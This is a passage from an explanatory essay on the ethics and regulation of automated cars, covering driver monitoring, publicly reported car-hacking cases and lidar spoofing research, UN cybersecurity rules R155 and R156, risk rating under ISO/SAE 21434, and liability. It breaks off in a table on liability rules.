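In Europe, carmakers need approval before they sell such systems, and separate United Nations regulations cover Levels 2 and 3. Regulation 171 applies to driver assistance at Level 2. The driver remains responsible throughout and has to catch the system's mistakes, so the car must check that she stays engaged. Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping at Level 3, which lets her stop watching until the system asks her to take over. If she doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop. Regulation 157 is therefore closer than Regulation 171 to the German rules on takeovers and safe conditions.

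The Dutch authority approved Tesla's FSD under Regulation 171, according to Popa, but the European Union has not voted on it yet. Because the authority sealed its review, outsiders can't see how it judged FSD's driver monitoring. The authority is still considering how to compare a car with a skilled human driver for automated lane keeping.

### Privacy, false alarms and misplaced trust

Many people would dislike a camera that watches their face on every trip. Bonnefon and colleagues support research into driver monitoring if it respects privacy and consent. Carmakers can limit the intrusion because the car needs to know only where the driver is looking now, so it can analyse each image and then delete it. Tesla's cars appear to have a separate setting for sharing cabin-camera data, judging by NHTSA's questions to the company. The takeover record that German rule 16 calls for doesn't require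 video either, since it only has to show who was in control and when.

A carmaker can require drivers to accept camera monitoring if they want to use driver assistance, since those who refuse can still own the car and drive it by hand. In the IIHS survey, drivers largely accepted several types of monitoring.

False alarms undermine a safeguard because people stop taking the alerts seriously or switch the system off. It matters little if annoying alerts lead a driver to give up automatic steering, but it would be much worse if she also switched off emergency braking. IIHS therefore requires that driving assistance work only while emergency braking and lane departure prevention are on. Better sensors would reduce false alarms.

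Good monitoring could also make drivers rely on it. A driver who trusts the car to alert her may look away more often, just as Soni and Fox's volunteers grew bolder because an operator could stop the vehicle. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous lapses in time. If drivers lapse five times as often because they trust it, there are still half as many uncaught lapses as there would be without it. The monitor would do more harm than good only if they lapsed more than ten times as often. With a monitor that catches only half of all lapses, that threshold falls to twice as often, so a mediocre monitor that drivers trust is more dangerous than a good one.

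## How could hacking an automated car cause a crash?

An attacker could crash an automated car by sending false commands to its engine, brakes or steering, or by deceiving its sensors. In a 2015 test, two researchers disabled a Jeep's transmission and then its brakes over a mobile network. In 2025, another team used a laser to hide a mock car from a research vehicle, which drove into it. No malicious hack is publicly known to have caused a road death.

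What the car does depends largely on the route the attacker takes:

| Route | What the attacker reaches | What the car might do | Furthest public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own mobile or Bluetooth connection | The entertainment unit and, in some cars, the driving controls behind it | Lose power, brake suddenly or fail to brake | Worked on a moving production car |
| The manufacturer's servers | Remote functions of customers' cars | Unlock, start or reveal its location | Worked on production cars, but without control of the driving |
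| Suppliers' software and over-the-air updates | Software inside the car | Change gear or cut the engine while moving | Researchers reached the controls but described no test on a moving car |
| Remote-assistance link | The help an automated car gets when it is stuck | Stop in traffic or follow a false instruction | None publicly known |
| Sensors | What the car perceives | Brake for nothing or fail to brake | A research vehicle hit a mock car at walking pace, and one production model missed altered stop signs |

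### The Jeep and the mobile network

The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek worked with a *Wired* reporter to show what they could do to a Jeep Cherokee on the road. The Jeep had no automated driving system, but its touch-screen entertainment unit was connected to both the Sprint mobile network and the computers that run the engine and brakes. An attacker needed access to Sprint's network, according to the CERT Coordination Center's warning about the flaw, *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015).

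The researchers disabled the Jeep's transmission, and the driver had to stop and restart the car to restore it. At low speeds they could also shut off the engine, brake abruptly or disable the brakes, but they could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible* reports that they later disabled the brakes and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

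An automated car's computers must be able to steer and brake at every speed, so an attacker who took control of them could probably do more than Miller and Valasek did.

Fiat Chrysler, which makes Jeeps, at first planned to offer a software update to the owners of 471,000 vehicles, but it recalled about 1.4 million after regulators urged it to. The company also blocked the attack inside the mobile network. This protected all the cars at once, whereas owners or dealers had to install the update in each car.

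Carmakers can reduce this danger by separating entertainment systems from driving controls, but Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) reports that poor separation is still a recurring problem. A newer attack had much milder effects. Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation* reports that researchers from PCA Cyber Security got into a Volkswagen ID.4 over Bluetooth and controlled its heating, wipers and sunroof. They also tracked the car as it moved and recorded a conversation inside. An attacker would have to stay within Bluetooth range and trick someone into accepting the connection. Volkswagen says the flaws never put anyone's safety at risk.

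Volkswagen took 18 months to start sending out a repair. Danila Parnishchev of PCA considers that too slow because AI is speeding up the discovery of software flaws, which leaves carmakers less time to fix them before attackers find them. He was speaking generally and did not say that AI had found flaws in a vehicle.

### Servers, suppliers and updates

An attacker who breaks into a manufacturer's servers does not need to be near a car. In November 2024 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw in Subaru's online service that affected every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that someone who knew only a customer's number plate could have started, stopped, unlocked or located her car. SecurityWeek reports that Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

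In early 2026 the same two researchers broke into the servers of two carmakers they have not named. Both companies used the same login software and had left its default administrator password, "admin", in place, according to Cybernews' *Two carmakers hacked using default “admin” password*. The researchers could unlock, start and track customers' cars. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that this access covered one company's connected cars in the United States and the other's in Australia, the United States and Canada. Both companies fixed the flaw about two hours after hearing of it. They were much faster than Volkswagen because the flaw was on their servers, not in the cars.

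These break-ins threaten drivers' privacy and make theft easier but are unlikely to cause a crash directly. Elbalad News' *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط* notes that the researchers did not gain control over steering, brakes or acceleration while a car was being driven.

In *Grand theft telematics* (2025), the Russian security company Kaspersky says its researchers got into a carmaker's systems through a flaw in a contractor's web application. From there they could install altered software in the unit that connects each car to the internet, and that unit gave them access to the engine and transmission. Kaspersky says an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine in any of the manufacturer's connected cars while it was moving.

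This would be one of the most dangerous kinds of attack, because it would give a hacker control of a moving car and access to an entire fleet. But Kaspersky, which sells security products, has not named the manufacturer and does not describe any test on a moving car.

A supplier may also serve several carmakers or fleets. Curry estimates in *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* that flaws at Spireon, which runs tracking devices for vehicle fleets, would have let an attacker send commands to 15.5 million vehicles. The attacker could have disabled the starters of police cars and ambulances in several large cities. People could die if an ambulance failed to start, though disabling a starter would not crash a moving vehicle.

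Chip.pl describes a study by Srijita Basu and colleagues of 413 security flaws reported in the car industry from 2022 to 2024. The share found outside the car, in phone apps, web services and cloud systems, had nearly tripled in a decade. Some of that increase may reflect where security researchers look, since testing a website is much cheaper than taking a car apart.

### When the car calls for help

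Robotaxis connect to remote workers for help when their software cannot determine how to proceed. An attacker who cut this link could leave many cars stranded, and one who could send messages over it might give them false instructions. A false instruction may do little harm if the car is designed to treat it as advice and keep checking for obstacles, but a car that follows instructions without checking could drive into traffic.

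A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 shows what might happen if a fleet lost this help, although no hacking was involved. A substation fire knocked out the traffic lights, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped instead of treating the dark lights as a stop sign. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* reports that requests overwhelmed the remote workers and that the cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Stopping is sensible when one car can't tell how to proceed, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block the emergency services.

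### Deceiving the sensors

An attacker can also change what the car's sensors detect without altering its software. Many automated cars use lidar, a sensor that measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. A stronger laser aimed at the sensor can hide a real object, so that the car fails to brake, or create a false one, so that it brakes unnecessarily. Sudden braking is especially dangerous if the driver behind is following too closely.

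Early attempts were fairly crude. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, a 2019 paper, describes indoor tests in which replaying recorded laser signals failed to make Baidu's driving software recognise an obstacle. The false signals produced far fewer points than a real car did.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, carried out a much more realistic attack. Earlier researchers had deceived lidar on vehicles moving at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. This team's device could aim at a lidar 110 metres away on a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour. It hid objects with a success rate of at least 96 per cent until the car was 20 metres away, which is about the distance a car needs to stop from that speed. If the hidden object stood next to the device, the car would detect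 it too late to stop.

The collision happened in a separate test, in which a small research vehicle running Autoware, an openly available driving program, failed to detect a mock car and hit it. Sato and colleagues ran this test at 5 kilometres per hour, at night, on a private road, so nobody has shown this attack causing a high-speed crash or working on a production car. The attack also assumes a straight, flat road and a sensor at a known height.

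According to *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on sensors, an attack that hides an object from a car's lidar can cause a collision only if the car relies mainly on lidar when it combines its sensor data, and if the attack continues without a break until the object is close. A car that gives enough weight to its cameras and radar might still stop. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, so they would not be vulnerable to an attack on lidar, but they have no second kind of sensor to correct for an attack on the cameras.

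Some ways of deceiving a car's sensors need no electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows in real tests that ordinary mirrors can make lidar miss objects or detect ones that are not there. The paper uses a simulator to test various mirror placements, so it is better evidence about the sensor than about crashes on real roads.

Altered road signs are the best-known example of this kind of attack. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, another 2019 paper, reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently deceived one commercial system in real driving. Later attacks, tested on more cars, mostly failed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four production car models by putting printed patterns on the signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, pattern and car,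 28 had no effect. The other two both hid a stop sign from the same model in all three attempts.

One reason for the low success rate may be that three of the four models kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. This makes a sign hard to hide, because the attack must work every time the camera could detect the sign. Suppose the camera has ten independent chances to detect it and the attack works 90 per cent of the time on each. The probability that the sign stays hidden is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign. If that attack works 10 per cent of the time on each chance, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

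Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour and checked only whether the sign appeared on the car's display. A driver watching the road can still read a sign that the car misses, but an automated car that missed a stop sign might drive into the junction unless it detected the crossing traffic or had the sign on its map.

### The record so far

Consumer Watchdog (2019), an American advocacy group, counted more than half a dozen high-profile hacks of connected cars and described all of them as harmless demonstrations. Fiat Chrysler said in 2015 that it knew of no malicious remote hack of its vehicles. Researchers also carried out the newer hacks and reported what they found. There is no publicly known attack on robotaxis carrying passengers.

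The lack of known deaths from car hacking is reassuring but incomplete evidence. No regulator appears to have confirmed that hacking has never killed anyone on the road, and investigators might mistake an engine that an attacker switched off for an ordinary breakdown. The lack of deaths may also reflect attackers' motives more than cars' defences, since a thief who can unlock a car has little reason to crash it.

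### Nobody ready to take over

An attentive driver can sometimes prevent a hack from becoming a crash. If the engine cuts out, she can steer onto the shoulder. She can help even more when an attacker uses a laser to hide a car from the lidar, because she can still see the car herself. But a driver who has stopped watching may not react in time.

A robotaxi passenger can't help if the car has no pedals or steering wheel. The car then has to reach a safe condition by itself, using computers and sensors that the attacker may have compromised. Even an attentive driver can't always prevent a crash. During a planned demonstration, the Jeep ended up in a ditch because its brakes didn't work.

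### One flaw, a million cars

Automated cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so they share its faults even when nobody attacks them. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and a creek swept it away. Waymo then recalled 3,800 robotaxis, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026). In June it recalled nearly 4,000 because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

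An attacker could trigger a fault in every car at the same moment, and could choose rush hour to do it. Accidental faults usually show up in one car at a time, when that car encounters a flood or an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, and the company can then correct the other cars. A simultaneous attack might give the company no first case to learn from.

An invented example shows how the danger from hacking differs from the danger from random faults. In a fleet of a million cars, each car has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance per year of developing a fault that kills someone, so faults cause ten expected deaths a year. All the cars also share a security flaw, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone exploits it. The attack would strike the 10 per cent of cars that are moving at the time, or 100,000 cars, and cause one death in every tenth car struck, for a total of 10,000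 deaths. Because the attack is so unlikely, the expected number of deaths from hacking is only one a year.

The last column of the table shows the same fleet running ten separate versions of the software, each with its own flaw and its own 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack.

| | Independent faults | One flaw shared by all cars | Ten flaws, each in a tenth of the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 1 | 1 |
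| Deaths in a single event | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | About 1 in 22,000 | 9,999 in 10,000 | About 999 in 1,000 |

An attack using the shared flaw would be harder for hospitals to cope with than the ordinary faults, even though it would cause only a tenth as much harm on average. In about 97 years out of 100, the faults would cause between 4 and 17 deaths, which hospitals can cope with. The attack would injure or kill thousands of people within minutes, while crashed cars blocked the roads that ambulances need. Dividing the software into ten versions would not change the average harm, because an attack on at least one version would be about ten times as likely, but the worst single attack would kill a tenth as many people. That benefit depends on the versions being truly separate. According to Chip.pl, competing carmakers use the same computer chips, so a flaw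 in one chip could affect several brands.

The average also depends on the yearly chance of an attack, which nobody knows. If it were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the shared flaw would cause as many expected deaths as all the ordinary faults. Even at that higher rate, there would be a 98 per cent chance of 20 years without an attack, so such a period would hardly help a regulator tell which rate was right. Past frequencies are also a poor guide because attackers respond to circumstances and may find a larger fleet more tempting.

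The assumption that one hacked car in ten causes a death is pessimistic, and no demonstration comes close to supporting it. Consumer Watchdog estimated that a rush-hour attack on connected cars in large American cities would kill about 3,000 people, RCR Wireless reports, but that estimate comes from a campaign group's hypothetical scenario. So far, researchers have publicly shown control of one moving car or access to millions of cars' remote functions, but not control of thousands of moving cars at once. Motor1's *Can Someone Really Hack Your Car?* points out that each attack depends on flaws in particular models.

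Even so, rare and enormous losses create a strong moral hazard for manufacturers. A company that spends too little on security saves money every year. In the example, it has a 99.8 per cent chance of going 20 years without an attack, and if one happens, passengers and other road users suffer most of the harm.

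## Which ethical requirements would prevent crashes caused by hacking?

Carmakers can block most of the remote attacks that researchers have demonstrated if they separate a car's driving controls from its connected services, design the car to accept only authenticated software, and fix security flaws for as long as the car is on the road. United Nations regulations that bind carmakers in the European Union already require much of this. But the regulations let manufacturers rate how dangerous each attack is, and manufacturers have a reason to understate the danger because they pay for security while others suffer most of the harm.

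### Confidence or harm?

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving addressed hacking in two of its 20 rules. Under rule 14, automated driving is justifiable only if conceivable attacks would not do enough harm to "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport". None of the 20 European recommendations by Bonnefon and colleagues mentions hacking.

A fleet could pass the test of a positive balance of risks, which measures average harm, and still fail rule 14. In the hypothetical fleet of a million cars with one shared flaw, hacking would barely affect the balance, but a single attack could kill 10,000 people.

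Public confidence is a poor measure of this danger because it depends on what people find out. If an attacker switched off a hundred engines over a year and investigators took them for breakdowns, people would trust the roads as much as before. Loss of confidence is also a very high threshold. If someone murdered a driver by disabling her brakes, people would be outraged, but most would go on driving. Her family would have a serious complaint against a company that had left the flaw open, but rule 14 does not cover it.

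Losing confidence in one form of transport can lead to deaths if people switch to a more dangerous one. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. A panic about hacking could have a similar effect if automated cars had become much safer than human drivers. But a rule about harm could cover those deaths too.

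It would be better to set one limit on the risk that attacks pose to any one person and another on the number of people a single attack could kill. The word "conceivable" also needs a limit, since no connected car could withstand every attack someone might imagine. Elsewhere in its report, the commission accepts that nobody can rule out attacks completely, and says that society's dependence on such systems can be justified as long as the risks are low.

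### Control over every car

Rule 13 concerns a system that could one day direct all road traffic, much as control centres direct trains. The commission calls this central control ethically questionable if it cannot safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of their vehicles. Nobody can guarantee this for a networked system, so a strict reading would forbid central control permanently. That seems too strict if central control saved far more lives than it endangered, but the burden of proof should be heavy because one break-in could affect every car in a country.

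The rule does not mention update servers, which already give manufacturers a kind of central power over cars. A company that sends software to a million cars does not steer any of them, but anyone who took over its update system could change how all of them drive. The reasoning behind the rule should therefore apply to update servers too.

The commission also describes a self-sufficient car, which drives using only the information it collects and stores itself. Such a car would miss some useful warnings, such as one about a traffic queue beyond the brow of a hill. A compromise would be to let outside messages make the car more cautious but never less. A false "all clear" then could not make the car ignore an obstacle, though a false warning could still slow it down, which can be dangerous in fast traffic.

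### Why carmakers spend too little on security

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives contribute at least as much to insecurity as technical problems do. His argument applies well to cars because, as with the extra sensor, buyers won't pay for protection they can't recognise. They can't tell from a test drive whether the company's server still has its default password.

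Holding manufacturers liable would help prevent common faults but would do much less to prevent rare, enormous attacks. Suppose the manufacturer of the hypothetical fleet must pay $10 million for every death its cars cause, and the company is worth $20 billion.

| | Ordinary faults | Attack on the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 1 |
| Expected loss a year, per car | $100 | $10 |
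| Loss in a single event | $10 million | $100 billion |
| What the company could pay in that event | $10 million | $20 billion |
| Company's expected cost a year, per car | $100 | $2 |

Better security that removed the threat of an attack for $4 per car a year would be worth buying, because it would prevent an expected loss of $10. But the company would save only $2, since it would go bankrupt after paying a fifth of the damage. It would therefore not buy the security, even though the law made it liable for every death. Regulators can correct this only with requirements that apply before an attack.

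### What each duty would stop

To cause a crash, a hacker usually has to find a flaw, get into a connected system, reach the driving controls, and make the car do something dangerous. She may then repeat the attack on other cars. Manufacturers can interrupt the attack at each stage, and two regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) make several of the necessary measures legal requirements. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), known as R155, covers cybersecurity, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), known as R156, covers software updates.

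| Duty | What it prevents | UN regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate driving controls from connected services | A hacker in the entertainment unit reaches the brakes | R155 lists breaches of this separation as a threat that manufacturers must consider |
| Accept only authenticated updates | A hacker installs altered software | Required by R156 |
| Reach a safe condition without the network | A lost or false signal leads to a crash | No direct requirement |
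| Provide security support for the car's life | A hacker uses a flaw found after the sale | R155 applies until the last car of the type is off the road |
| Let outside researchers report flaws | A criminal finds the flaw first | No direct requirement |
| Keep logs | Investigators mistake an attack for a breakdown | R155 requires data for analysing attacks |
| Repair or recall promptly | The same attack works on more cars | R155 requires action "within a reasonable timeframe" |

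Authentication usually relies on a digital signature. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the car rejects any software whose signature does not match. This protects the whole fleet until someone steals the key, so R155 also calls for secure storage of keys. Software with a valid signature can still be unsafe to install. A hacker could send an old signed version with a known flaw, a threat that R155 also lists. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, notes that R156 provides for a return to the previous version after a failed update. Designers therefore have to allow this return without letting hackers install old versions.

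A car should be able to reach a safe condition without the network or human help, since a hacker may have cut the connection or taken it over. The German commission suggests that the car confirm it has installed all critical updates before driving itself, and otherwise leave the automated function off. The car should check before a trip starts. If it checked on the road, someone who blocked the update server could stop thousands of cars in traffic, much as the San Francisco power cut stopped Waymo's robotaxis.

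A manufacturer's duties under R155 continue after production stops, until no cars of that type remain in use. If the manufacturer neglects them, an authority can withdraw its approval of the car type. That matters little for a model the company no longer sells, but the authority can also withdraw the company's general security certificate, which all its models depend on. Neither threat would influence a bankrupt manufacturer, so somebody else would have to maintain its cars or switch off their automated functions.

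Logs can help a manufacturer recognize an attack that would otherwise look like a fault, and find other cars with the same problem. But a record of everything a car does also shows where its owner goes. R155 requires monitoring to respect drivers' privacy, particularly their right to consent. A manufacturer could reduce the conflict between security and privacy by keeping most data in the car and collecting only signs of tampering.

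None of these duties would stop a laser aimed at a car's lidar, because the hacker never breaks into the car's software. R155 suggests comparing data from different sources to detect manipulation, but does not require a second kind of sensor. Requiring one would also help in fog and glare, but it would be expensive for Tesla, whose cars rely on cameras.

### How a car gets approval

*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the two regulations as "audit based". Under R155, a manufacturer must first show that it has a system for managing security from development until the last car is off the road. If the approval authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each type of car. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) uses separate report forms for the audit of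 the company and the tests of the car.

For each type of car, the manufacturer assesses the risks, protects the car against them, and tests whether the protection works. It has to consider a long list of threats, including dishonest staff, stolen keys, default settings left over from development, and attacks through its servers. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample car, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. After approval, the manufacturer reports on attacks at least once a year and confirms that its protection still works.

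R156 requires a similar certificate for updates. The manufacturer has to record what each update changes and which cars will receive it. If installing an update while driving would be unsafe, the car must not be drivable during installation. When a certificate runs out, the authority may withdraw approval of the company's cars under R155, but existing approvals remain valid under UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish text of R156.

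Only vehicle manufacturers can get approval under R155, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency, so they have to use contracts to hold suppliers to security requirements. This is a weak point because a flaw in one supplier's component can affect several brands. In May 2026 a UN working group was setting up a subgroup to develop separate approvals for components, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

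### Europe, the United States and China

In the EU, R155 has applied to new types of car since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. Neither regulation gives outside researchers a way to report flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers of most connected products to have a policy for handling such reports, but it exempts cars covered by the vehicle approval rules. Makers of connected doorbells, for example, will therefore have a clearer duty to handle researchers' reports than carmakers do, even though such reports revealed nearly all the known car hacks.

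The United States does not apply R155. Its manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA has relied mainly on voluntary security guidance and its power to order recalls, as with the Jeep in 2015. NHTSA can therefore act once someone has found a dangerous flaw, but companies do not have to prove beforehand that they have looked for such flaws. In January 2025, the Department of Commerce issued a binding rule that bans certain software and hardware for connected cars from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with software in 2027 models. The rule may reduce the danger of foreign sabotage, but it does not address security flaws left by other suppliers, such as unchanged default passwords.

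China has two mandatory national standards, GB 44495-2024 on vehicle security and GB 44496-2024 on software updates, which have applied to new models since January 2026. The security standard requires an audit of the manufacturer, as R155 does, and also sets specific technical requirements and tests for the car. These tests are easier to enforce than a general duty to take proportionate measures, but hackers may find a weakness that the tests do not cover.

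### Rating a false command to brake

R155 requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. Carmakers generally use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle security. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) applies it to a car that brakes fully at high speed for no reason and hits another vehicle. Suppose a hacker could cause this by sending a false command through the manufacturer's remote service.

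Analysts first identify what needs protection, which here is the messages that control the brakes. They then rate the harm as severe, the highest of four grades, because a high-speed collision can kill. Next, they work out how a hacker could cause such a collision. She might break into the manufacturer's server, send a command to the unit that connects the car to the internet, and get from there to the brake controller.

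The analysts also have to rate how feasible an attack is. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes the standard's most detailed example method, which gives more points to more difficult attacks. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. If the harm would be severe, these ratings lead to risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2, respectively.

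The table uses these points for an invented attack, before and after somebody publishes instructions for it.

| Difficulty | First hacker | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
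| Total | 26 | 4 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |
| Risk value | 2 | 5 |

The car, the flaw and the possible harm are the same in both columns, but the risk value rises from 2 to 5 because somebody has published how to carry out the attack. Breier and Hou find similar increases in their study of attacks on car hardware. The standard also includes a simpler rating method, which treats every attack over a network as highly feasible, so the risk value would be 5 even before publication. A manufacturer that chose the more detailed method could justify doing much less about the flaw.

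Once the manufacturer has a risk value, it can avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. To avoid it, the manufacturer would remove any connection between the remote service and the brakes. This is probably the best choice for a private car, because the owner doesn't need a remote service to stop her car at motorway speed. A robotaxi company, however, may want to stop a car remotely in an emergency. It could reduce the risk by allowing the remote service only to request a stop, while the car's software uses the car's own sensors to determine when and how to brake.

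Sharing the risk, for example through insurance or a supplier contract, changes who pays but does not make an attack harder. A company that retains a risk on the basis of assumptions has to record its reasons.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Suppose the manufacturer adds a barrier that rejects braking commands from outside the car. Even with the published instructions, a hacker would now need expert skill and up to six months to get past it. The attack would score 23 points, so its feasibility would be low and its risk value 3. Whether the manufacturer has to do more depends on the highest risk value it accepts. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) singles out threats rated above 3, so a manufacturer using that threshold could stop at this barrier. If it accepted only risks of 2 or less, it would have to add another.

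How much hacking risk to accept is an ethical choice, because it determines how much danger other people must face so that the manufacturer can save money. R155 requires the company's measures to be "proportionate" but does not set an acceptable level of risk. The driver behind, who may hit a hacked car when it brakes, has no say in the decision. Regulators could at least require companies to publish the level of risk they accept. That would not help hackers, who need to know about particular flaws.

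The line should also not depend too much on whether anyone has published an attack. If the company rates the false command at 2 and does nothing, it may have only days to repair a million cars after someone publishes instructions for the attack. A careful analyst would therefore rate the flaw as if its details were already public.

The other ethical question is whether the requirements account for fleet size. The standard rates harm by its consequences for road users, as *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* explains, but its highest grade is severe. A single death already rates as severe, so 10,000 deaths would get the same rating. R155 defines risk as possible harm to an organisation or an individual and has no criterion for the number of cars a hacker could reach. A company may add one, since the standard allows extra categories of harm, but this is voluntary and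 would raise the company's costs.

In an example from Breier and Hou, a hacker buys a spare part, takes it apart in a workshop, and looks for a secret key. The danger is limited if the key works in only one car, but if the manufacturer has used the same key in every car of the model, the hacker may be able to attack all of them. Two of the standard's three example methods give both attacks very low feasibility because both attacks begin with physical access, though the necessary equipment can cost as little as a few tens of dollars.

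Regulators could set a minimum security standard that protects every individual and require more from a manufacturer when one attack could reach many cars. For example, the manufacturer might have to use a different key in each car, require two separate teams to approve every update, and send new software to a few hundred cars before the rest. The objection that each person deserves the same protection, whatever the fleet size, is only a reason against lowering the standard for small fleets. The owner of a rare sports car is in no less danger from a given flaw than the owner of a popular hatchback, so a small manufacturer should not be allowed to offer less security.

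### Would the rules have stopped the known hacks?

R155 would probably have stopped the 2015 Jeep attack, or at least made it much harder. Its list of threats includes internet connections left open unnecessarily and ways to bypass the separation between networks. The researchers bypassed that separation to get from the entertainment unit to the engine and brakes. A manufacturer that carefully checked its cars against the list would have looked for both weaknesses.

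The rules are less reliable against flaws in servers. R155 requires protection against unauthorised access to servers, so the default "admin" password that Curry and Shah found in early 2026 would clearly violate it. But an authority that examines documents and a sample car might never try the password on the live server. Many of the affected cars were in the United States and Canada, where R155 does not apply. The Subaru flaw of 2024 affected cars in Japan, which applies R155, though it is unclear whether those models were approved under it.

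The attack Kaspersky described combined a contractor's insecure web application with altered software in the car. R155 covers suppliers, and proper authentication should have made the car reject the software, so the rules would have prevented the attack if the manufacturer had followed them thoroughly. In the Volkswagen ID.4, the researchers reached the wipers and heating but not the brakes, so separation of the driving controls seems to have worked. R155 does not settle whether it was reasonable to take 18 months to start repairing the flaws. That delay might be reasonable for flaws affecting a sunroof, but hardly for flaws affecting brakes.

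Probably none of these rules would have stopped the laser attack on lidar. A manufacturer could list it as a threat and test for it, but approval does not guarantee that the car would detect an obstacle during the attack.

### Procedures or results

Critics can fairly object that these regulations certify procedures more than results. Under R155, the authority tests a sample car to check whether it has the protection the manufacturer described. The manufacturer has to test whether this protection works, and its own risk ratings largely determine what the authority examines most closely. An attack that the manufacturer wrongly rates as unlikely may therefore get little attention from either.

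The rating method is loose enough that a company could easily make that mistake. Breier and Hou examined an attack in which an electromagnetic pulse disrupts a chip while it checks an update. The attack's feasibility could receive any of the four grades, depending on who the attacker was and whether the attack method was already known. If the harm was rated major, one grade below severe, the risk value ranged from 1 to 4. An auditor can check that the company followed the rating method and still have no good reason to prefer one of these values.

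The best argument for auditing a company's procedures is that regulators cannot observe how secure a car is. Years without an attack are weak evidence of security, and a car that resists every known attack today may be vulnerable next month. A fixed list of technical tests would also become outdated, whereas a company with good procedures can respond to new threats. R155 addresses some of the weaknesses of auditing. Authorities must share their methods with each other before granting their first approvals, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to find a lenient country, and they can withdraw a certificate if a company responds inadequately to attacks.

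This reply justifies auditing procedures, but not auditing procedures alone. Regulators cannot measure how many attacks a car will suffer, but they can pay a skilled team to attack the car and the servers behind it, and see how far the team gets in three months. If the team reached the brakes, regulators would know that the paperwork was wrong, though if it failed, someone else might still succeed. Breier and Hou propose a related rule for hardware, under which a manufacturer gets no credit for a component's resistance to attack until it has the required evidence. If regulators applied this rule to the whole car, a company that skipped the tests would have to assume that the attack works and pay for other protection.

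## Who should pay, and who is to blame, when the car was driving?

If an automated driving system causes a crash, an insurer should pay the victim quickly, and the manufacturer should bear most of the cost because it has the most power to make the system safer. It is harder to decide who should pay when a driver was using driver assistance, because the driver and the manufacturer can both help prevent such crashes, and each has less reason to do so when the other pays. In 2025 an American jury divided responsibility for one such crash between the driver and Tesla, and Tesla is appealing the verdict.

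### Compensation, incentive and blame

Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist because of a software fault that reasonable testing would not have revealed. The cyclist needs money for her hospital bills whether or not anyone was careless. Making the company pay would give it a reason to look harder for such faults, but if its engineers did their work well, nobody deserves blame.

The three aims can conflict. Di and colleagues note that making people pay only if they were at fault can encourage everyone to be careful, yet leave the victim with nothing when a crash happens anyway. Imprisoning a driver doesn't pay the victim's bills or fix the software. Insurance makes it easier to treat the aims separately, because an insurer can pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever the law holds responsible.

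### What each rule does to care

| Rule | Driver's care | Manufacturer's care | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence: whoever took too little care pays | Strong incentive if a court can tell whether she was watching | Strong incentive for precautions a court can judge, weak for research it can't | Has to prove fault, so has reason to be careful |
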